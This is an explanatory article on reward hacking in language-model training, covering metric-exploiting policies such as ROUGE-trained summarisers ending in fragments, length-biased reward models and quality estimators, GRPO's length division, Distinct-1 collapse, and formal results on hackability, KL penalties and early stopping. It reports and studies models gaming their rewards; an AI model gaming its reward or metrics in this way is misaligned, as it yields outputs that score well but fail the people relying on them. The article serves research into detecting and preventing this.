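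Summarisation researchers had similar trouble with ROUGE. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used three methods to train a model to summarise news articles: ordinary training on human summaries, reinforcement learning on ROUGE alone, and a mixture of the two. The reward was ROUGE-L, which counts the words that a summary and its reference share in the same order. Five people rated the summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

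| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 38.3 | 35.5 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE alone | 41.2 | 39.1 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.9 | 36.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE scores in the table wrote by far the least readable summaries. Its most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences at the end of a summary. One summary of a motor race ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. .", yet its ROUGE-1 score was 50, against 42 for the ordinary model's summary of the same article. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off.

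The formula helps to explain why. The ROUGE scores in the table balance precision and recall by taking their harmonic mean, known as F1. If $m$ words match in a summary of $c$ words with a reference of $r$ words, this comes to

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

Suppose the next word has a chance $p$ of adding a match. Writing it raises the expected score if

$$\frac{2(m+p)}{c+r+1} > \frac{2m}{c+r} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

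Under Distinct-1, adding a word raises the expected score only if the word's chance of being new exceeds the current score, which is close to 1 for a short text. Under ROUGE, the word's chance of matching the reference only has to exceed half the current score. For the ordinary model, that threshold is about 18% with ROUGE-L and about 7% with ROUGE-2, on which the model averaged only 14.8. If Paulus and colleagues used the same balanced score as their reward, adding an unnecessary "in" or "and" could easily raise the expected reward. The lower threshold would also explain why ROUGE-2 produced the longest summaries.

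The mixture repaired the endings but lost some of the ROUGE gain. Ordinary training makes the next word in a human summary more probable, and human summaries seldom end in fragments. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) compared several metrics using the same human ratings, and its results support this choice. A language model's probability score tracked readability better than ROUGE did, but relevance less well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) proposed replacing the reward instead. They blamed exact word matching for repetitive and incoherent summaries, so they rewarded similarity of meaning, and human judges preferred the resulting summaries.

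### Translation scores that fall with length

Translation researchers often use *quality estimators*, models that score a translation without a reference. These have no visible divisor, but they can learn a length bias from their training data. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias with professional translations between English and ten other languages. They treated these translations as free of errors. They joined the first five segments of each document one at a time, with each segment one or two sentences long. Every added segment was correct, so the score should have stayed the same.

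All six estimators in this test gave lower scores to five segments than to one in every language pair. On the 100-point scale, 4 points are deducted for a minor error and 20 for a major one. MetricX-24's scores fell by 4 to 8 points, equivalent to one or two minor errors. The largest fall was 13.5 points.

This test changes the amount of source text, which a translation policy can't do during training. A second test is a better guide to how the policy would behave. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rephrase translations and kept 1,759 pairs in which two professional annotators independently judged the shorter and longer versions equally good. An estimator with no length bias would prefer the shorter version half the time.

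| Estimator | Fall from one segment to five | Preferred the shorter version, from English | Preferred the shorter version, into English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetricX-24 | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 2.5–9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | – | 40.6% | 42.2% |

With roughly 850 to 900 pairs in each direction, any result within about three points of 50% could be chance. Outside that margin, MetricX-24 favored short translations from English, CometKiwi favored short translations into English, and Gemini favored long ones. Qwen had the largest fall in the first test but no clear preference in the second. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a translator on any of these scores, so how far a policy would exploit them is unknown. Whether the policy would shorten or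 lengthen its translations would depend on the estimator, and a designer can't infer which from the joined passages.

They traced the fall in MetricX-24's scores to its training data, in which few long examples are free of errors. Larger versions of the model were no less biased. To correct this, they trained a version to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplied its prediction by the length to get a total. This reduced the fall for passages of more than three segments and changed accuracy on standard tests by at most 1.5 points. Giving the estimator a reference translation also reduced the bias.

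The multiplication at the end matters if the score is used as a reward. A policy rewarded for a low error rate could lower that rate by adding error-free words instead of making fewer errors. For example, two errors in 50 words give a rate of 0.04 per word, and adding 50 error-free words halves it to 0.02.

### Emotion words and ignored synonyms

In other tasks, the metric ignores some of what the model writes, so the extra text isn't penalized. In *AffectGPT-R1*, first posted in 2025, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list a speaker's emotions from short videos. The metric first merges synonyms, such as "happy" and "joyful", and then groups the words using five *emotion wheels*, diagrams that sort specific emotions into broad families. It calculates F1 between the resulting sets for each wheel and averages the five scores.

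If the correct answer is "happy", then "happy, joyful, cheerful" scores the same, because all three words count as one. Adding near-synonyms therefore doesn't lower the score where an emotion wheel puts them in the same family, and it may produce a match on another wheel that groups them differently. The model learned to write long lists of redundant emotion words. The KL penalty might have limited these lists, but Lian and colleagues had removed it because it held back performance.

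They then multiplied the reward by one of three length penalties, which apply only when the model gives more words than the correct answer has. Below, $k$ is the number of words in the correct answer and $a$ is the number the model gives. The scores come from their follow-up paper, *AffectGPT-RL*, and use the same metric, scaled to 100, on 532 test videos.

| Penalty factor | Factor for 8 words when 4 are correct | Factor for 2 words when 1 is correct | Score, one run | Score, average of three runs |
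| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 | – |
| $\log k / \log a$ | 0.67 | 0 | 68.05 | 68.00 |
| $k/a$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| $1/(a-k+1)$ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 67.60 | 67.74 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists, though the researchers report this only as a yes or no, without giving the lengths. Even the strictest penalty kept most of the gain over the earlier model without reinforcement learning, which scored 62.52. The averages over three runs are too close to show which penalty is best, but the researchers advise against the strictest one because it caused what they call reward degradation.

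They describe the logarithmic penalty as the mildest, which is true for longer lists. But if the correct answer is a single word, $\log k$ is 0 and any answer of two or more words earns nothing, so a designer would have to treat that case separately. All three penalties also take the right length from a correct answer, which a playlist or an open-ended story doesn't have.

The penalties may not have entirely stopped the model from producing surplus emotion words. On some tests where it only had to tell positive feelings from negative ones, it did slightly worse than the earlier model, and the researchers partly blame these extra words. The published scores suggest that the model that did worse was the version with the logarithmic penalty.

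### Reward models that prefer long answers

Chatbot developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers that people have compared. People tend to choose longer answers, so the reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Singhal and others in which rewarding length alone reproduced much of the improvement from training on human preferences.

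*ODIN* (2024) first tests ways to control answer length during reinforcement learning. Because a judge may also prefer longer answers, it compares models' win rates at similar answer lengths. A stronger KL penalty kept answers from growing too long, but it also lowered the model's win rate. Capping the reward helped only with careful tuning, since a low cap also hid real improvements. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward for each token helped more reliably. But the relation between reward and length can change as the policy changes, so an amount that is right at the start may be wrong later.

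They then changed the reward model itself. It gives each answer two scores, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$), and learns to predict human choices from their sum. For a preferred answer $w$ and a rejected answer $l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r^Q_w + r^L_w - r^Q_l - r^L_l\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. A second term separates the two scores:

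$$\big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimising this expression pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards 0 and the length score's correlation towards 1. When people prefer an answer mainly because it is long, the length score can account for their choice, so the quality score doesn't have to. The researchers discard the length score before reinforcement learning begins.

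This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length. With two policy-gradient methods, the resulting models also had higher win rates at a given length than models trained with the usual reward model, even after the researchers tuned caps and length penalties for the latter.

Forcing the correlation to zero may remove part of a legitimate link between length and quality, since some long answers are better because they are more complete. A correlation also measures only a straight-line relation in the answers given to the reward model, so the quality score could still favour some lengths over others, or become biased on the unusual answers that a policy produces later in training. Length bias is still an open research problem in 2026. Zhang and colleagues cite a paper from that year by Kangwen Zhao and others that tries to reduce the bias by fitting it. Gemini's preference for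 longer translations suggests that recent language models also have the bias when they act as judges.

### Division by length inside GRPO

The training algorithm can change output lengths even if the reward has no length bias. In its original form, GRPO averages the update over the tokens of each response before averaging over the responses. Leaving out its other terms, the quantity it maximises is

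$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} A_i \log \pi(o_{i,t})$$

where $G$ is the number of responses to the prompt, $|o_i|$ is the length of response $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage, meaning how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Each token therefore gets a push of $A_i/|o_i|$, whereas the basic policy gradient would give it $A_i$.

| Response | Advantage | Tokens | Push per token |
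| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, short | +1 | 100 | +0.0100 |
| Right, long | +1 | 400 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong, short | −1 | 100 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong, long | −1 | 400 | −0.0025 |

Among right answers, the short one gets more encouragement. Among wrong answers, the long one gets less discouragement. A model that is failing at a problem can therefore reduce its penalty by writing more. Zichen Liu and others described this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) and proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by each response's length. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation. (DARLING's version of GRPO changes the averaging of the loss as well.)

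Before blaming the metric for a change in length, an experimenter should rule out the effect of the original GRPO's division by response length. If the reward is Distinct-1, a 5-token response may score as far above average as a 200-token response scores below it. The division then weights each token of the short response 40 times as heavily. Distinct-1 would still be the reason for favouring the short response, but the algorithm could make the collapse faster than the metric alone would. In DIVER, responses grew much longer when wrong answers earned a diversity bonus. If Hu and colleagues kept the original division, it may have contributed to that growth.

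Fixing the problem with a length penalty doesn't show what caused it, because a penalty discourages long outputs whatever produced them. The emotion-word lists, for example, shrank under all three penalties, but they would also have shrunk if GRPO had been responsible. The better evidence against GRPO in that case is that the objective Lian and colleagues published doesn't divide by length, provided that their code follows it.

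A more direct test is to repeat the training with the same divisor for every response, such as the maximum length, and to add a control run that rewards only correctness. If outputs still change length with the fixed divisor, but not in the control run, the metric is probably the cause. It also helps to measure right and wrong answers separately, because GRPO's division tends to shorten right answers and lengthen wrong ones, and an overall average can hide both changes.

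## When a useful measure fails under optimisation

When Liu and colleagues compared dialogue methods, Distinct-1 agreed fairly well with human ratings. That correlation describes only the replies they compared, and the methods all wrote replies of similar length. But Distinct-1 gives a one-word reply the top score, and training produces more of whatever scores well, including kinds of output that were too rare to affect the correlation.

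### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of failure in 1975, after observing that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

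*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is the goal plus a random error, the highest-scoring outputs tend to have favourable errors as well as good true values. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Distinct-1 is noisy because a policy with a narrow vocabulary will sometimes write 50 words with few repeats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the size of this effect for normally distributed values. If the noise and the goal have equal variance, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is luck, so a higher score still means a better output on average. This noise makes progress slower than it looks, but it can't explain why a policy would cut its replies to one word.

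*Extremal* Goodhart explains this failure. Selection pushes the outputs into a region where the relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Distinct-1 tracks variety among replies of 8 to 11 words, but the replies with the highest scores are mostly much shorter.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the score without affecting the goal, like a teacher who changes students' grades instead of teaching them more. Length and variety both affect Distinct-1, so a policy can raise the score by changing only the length of its output.

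*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party that responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. In their model of this "cobra effect", the agent finds a cause of the metric that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the metric, and changes that cause to collect the reward. This model fits Distinct-n as a reward most closely. The designer is the regulator, the policy is the agent, and length is the cause that hardly varied before training. The policy doesn't need to intend anything, because the gradient makes high-scoring endings more probable.

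The labels overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge, and the best one depends partly on the method of optimisation. Picking the highest-scoring reply from an already trained chatbot is selection, so any preference for short replies is extremal. A policy that learns to produce its end marker sooner changes the length itself, so the causal and cobra labels fit better.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ greatly. Distinct-1 can produce the strong form when reply length is not fixed, because shortening a reply can raise its score while usually reducing the number of different words it contains.

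### An example with a KL penalty

A KL penalty limits this drift but doesn't remove the incentive. As with the medical answers, the best policy reweights the starting policy $\pi_0$ according to each output's reward $R(y)$ and the penalty weight $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. At that policy, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't improve the objective, so $R(y) - \beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must be the same for every output. Rearranging gives $\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\exp(R(y)/\beta)$.

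Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to write a 10-word reply and a 50-word reply. Typical Distinct-1 scores are 0.95 for the short replies and 0.75 for the long ones. The difference of 0.20 multiplies the odds of a short reply by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 55 at $\beta = 0.05$.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of 10-word replies | Average Distinct-1 | Average number of different words |
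| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 0.85 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.87 | 20.7 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.93 | 12.8 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.95 | 10.0 |

Distinct-1 rises only because the model writes long replies less often, and the writing is no more varied than before. If every reply of a given length has the typical score for that length, the formula multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so the mix of replies at each length stays the same.

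The total KL divergence is also a poor warning sign. Abandoning long replies altogether would move the policy by only $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. By the formula Gao and colleagues use, picking the best of $n$ samples gives a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so this change moves the policy about as far as picking the best of four or five. They warn that small but well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence. In their experiments, where a large reward model stood in for human judgement, a stronger KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It didn't improve the result for a given KL divergence, although they suspect this finding depends on their training settings.

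### When one reward can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average totals that policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if the set of available policies contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

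One strict reversal is enough. If there is none, improving a policy under one reward can never make it worse under the other.

They prove that this safety is very rare. Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, each reward depends only on the current state and action, and policies may choose actions with any probabilities. Then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result also holds for smaller sets of policies that leave some room to adjust every probability. A text generator with a maximum length fits this setting if the state is the whole text so far.

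Skalse and colleagues' example of a cleaning robot shows why randomness matters. The owner values cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. If the robot either always or never cleans a given room, the proxy can't rank a worse policy above a better one. If the robot can choose at random, it can. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic 80% of the time scores 0.8 on the proxy but 1.8 on the true reward.

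Skalse and colleagues show that, for a finite set of policies, every reward has another nontrivial reward that forms an unhackable pair with it but ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a condition in this theorem, requiring that the policies not all lie on a single line when each is represented by how often it takes each action in each state.

We can apply the definition to Distinct-1 by treating the number of different words as the true reward, although that number is itself only a stand-in for variety as people judge it. If every output has 30 words, the two rewards are unhackable because they rank all policies identically, but they become hackable if the length can vary by even one word. For example, a policy that always writes 29 words, 20 of them different, scores 0.690 on Distinct-1. A policy that always writes 30 words, with 20 different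 words half the time and 21 the other half, produces more different words on average but has an average score of only 0.683.

The definition treats that reversal and the switch to 10-word replies alike, although the reversal loses half a word and the switch loses 28. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that knowing two rewards are hackable doesn't tell us whether the resulting policy will be beneficial or harmful. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition arguably too strict and say hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

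### Proxies that correlate at the start

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, uses a less demanding definition. It requires only a positive correlation, $r$, between the proxy and the true reward under a starting policy, and it calls the proxy hackable if maximising it can leave the true reward lower than under that policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, maximising average speed leads the automated cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moves freely while other drivers wait indefinitely.

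Whether Distinct-1 qualifies depends on how much the starting policy's lengths vary. It doesn't qualify in the example with equal shares of short and long replies, because the replies with higher scores have fewer different words. Suppose instead that 99.9% of replies have 50 words, half of them with 35 different words and half with 40. The remaining 0.1% have 10 words, of which 9.5 are different on average. The correlation between Distinct-1 and the number of different words is then 0.89. If 1% of replies are short, the correlation falls to 0.34, and if more than about 2.2% are short, it is negative.

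The table shows the best policy for the version with a correlation of 0.89 (scoring every short reply at 0.95).

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Share of 10-word replies | Average Distinct-1 | Average number of different words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.75 | 37.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.77 | 38.5 |
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 0.79 | 38.4 |
| 0.02 | 78% | 0.92 | 16.1 |

At first the policy favours the more varied long replies, as the designer wanted. Once it writes almost nothing else, most of the reward it can still gain comes from short replies. The proxy is hackable under the definition because always writing short replies gets the highest score in this example.

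The size of the reward gap matters as much as the rarity of the bad output. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the least acceptable of three outputs starts with a probability of 2% and has the highest reward by only 0.02. A KL penalty keeps it less likely than the most acceptable one unless $\beta$ falls below about 0.006. The short replies above start 20 times rarer but still take over at $\beta = 0.02$, because their reward is 0.15 higher than that of the best long replies.

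Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on what happens to the true reward. If $\Delta R$ and $\Delta\tilde R$ are the changes in the average true and proxy rewards, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are their standard deviations under the starting policy, then

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde R}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

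Here $\chi^2$ is another measure of the distance between the two policies. For single replies, it is the average ratio of a reply's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, minus 1, where the average is over the new policy's replies. The bound applies only if the starting policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy does.

It suggests replacing the KL penalty with a penalty of $\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any policy whose gain in proxy reward exceeds this penalty must also have a higher true reward. In the example, switching entirely to short replies raises the proxy reward by 0.20, but the penalty is 0.72, so the switch lowers the total. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.02$ is only 0.14 for the same switch, which is less than the gain.

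The designer needs to know $r$ to set that penalty. A sample of 500 replies from the starting policy has a 61% chance of containing no short ones. In such a sample, every reply has 50 words, so Distinct-1 and the number of different words correlate perfectly. The designer would then estimate $r$ as 1 and set the penalty to zero.

In language-model experiments, the advantage of the $\chi^2$ penalty over the KL penalty was also modest, and far smaller than the benefit of using either one. With a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, training without a penalty lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised it from 16.37 to 16.81, and training with the best $\chi^2$ penalty raised it to 16.94.

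*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* extends this idea by training the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It also derives a revised bound, which allows a loss of 28 different words for the complete switch to short replies, exactly the loss that occurs. The original bound allows about 30. For outputs that the starting policy never produces, the worst case has no limit, because a correlation measured under that policy does not depend on them.

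### Stopping early

In the second example, training would have helped if it had stopped in time. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when to stop in small artificial environments such as grids and random networks of states. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as optimisation of the proxy continued.

We can represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The true reward and the proxy then become directions in the same space, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. If the angle is below 90 degrees, following the proxy almost always raises the true reward at first. The policy eventually reaches a limit, such as a probability that can't go below zero, and has to change direction. After that, following the proxy can reduce the true reward.

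Their rule requires an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle. Training stops when the next step would gain too little proxy reward for the distance it moves the visit counts $\eta$:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}) - J(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

Here $J$ is the average proxy total and $\lVert R \rVert$ is the size of the proxy reward, ignoring any part that can't affect the ranking of policies. Below this threshold, performance on some true reward within the angle $\theta$ would get worse.

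The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments, because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any permitted true reward would decrease. The guarantee does not hold if the true angle is larger than $\theta$. Visit counts are also impractical to calculate for a language model because the number of possible texts is enormous.

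Early stopping doesn't help when optimising the reward makes results worse from the start. In the example with equal shares of short and long replies, even a little optimisation lowers the number of different words. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that some imperfect proxies can improve on current performance if one constrains the optimisation enough. A designer still has to find out whether a particular reward is one of them.

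### Checks for a candidate reward

The easiest check is to score texts of equal length that people have judged to be more or less varied. If the formula doesn't give the more varied texts higher scores, it isn't measuring variety. This comparison can't detect length bias because the texts are all the same length, so the designer should also cut them to several lengths and plot the scores. Both tests cover only ordinary writing. The moving-average ratio would probably pass them, even though a policy can get a perfect score by repeating one passage forever.

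A designer can catch that kind of fault before training by writing down the output that maximises the formula. For Distinct-1, this is a single word or any other text without repeats, and for EAD it is a list of the whole vocabulary. If several outputs tie for the maximum, the designer should check them all, because training may find a bad one even when others are good. This check misses loopholes that score below the maximum. The models that added remarks after a correct answer were far below the maximum score, but each remark raised their score. Following the definition by Skalse and colleagues, a designer can also look for easy changes that raise the score but make the output worse, such as deleting the last sentence or adding a digression. A learned reward model has no simple formula to maximise by hand, so the designer can only try such changes.

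During training, the designer can track output length and a measure of variety that isn't in the reward, such as DARLING's count of responses with different meanings. The distribution of lengths is more useful than the average, which can stay the same when some replies shrink and others grow. The variety measure must have different faults from the one in the reward. Distinct-2 would be a poor check on a Distinct-1 reward, because shortening replies usually raises both.

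*Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes tracking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over a moving window and treating a drift towards zero as a warning. With Distinct-1, the warning can later disappear, because once nearly every reply has 10 words, the score correlates almost perfectly with the number of different words. Only the record of reply lengths then still shows the collapse.

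People should then compare the trained model's outputs with the starting model's. Ratings collected before training can't replace this comparison because early outputs may not show the problem, just as 500 early samples may contain no short replies. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, using clinical notes and a task about telling users what they want to hear. They used expert labels to correct an automatic judge, then trained a model on the judge's scores. Reward hacking persisted when the labelled outputs came from the starting model. It decreased when they came from a model already optimised against the judge, with extra weight on that model's less likely outputs.

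Human comparisons can miss problems too. People who see one reply at a time can't notice that every user gets the same one, so they need to see sets of replies as well. They may also prefer longer answers, which would hide padding, and a small sample can miss a rare failure. If training continues, the designer has to repeat the comparison, because further optimisation can make that rare failure common.
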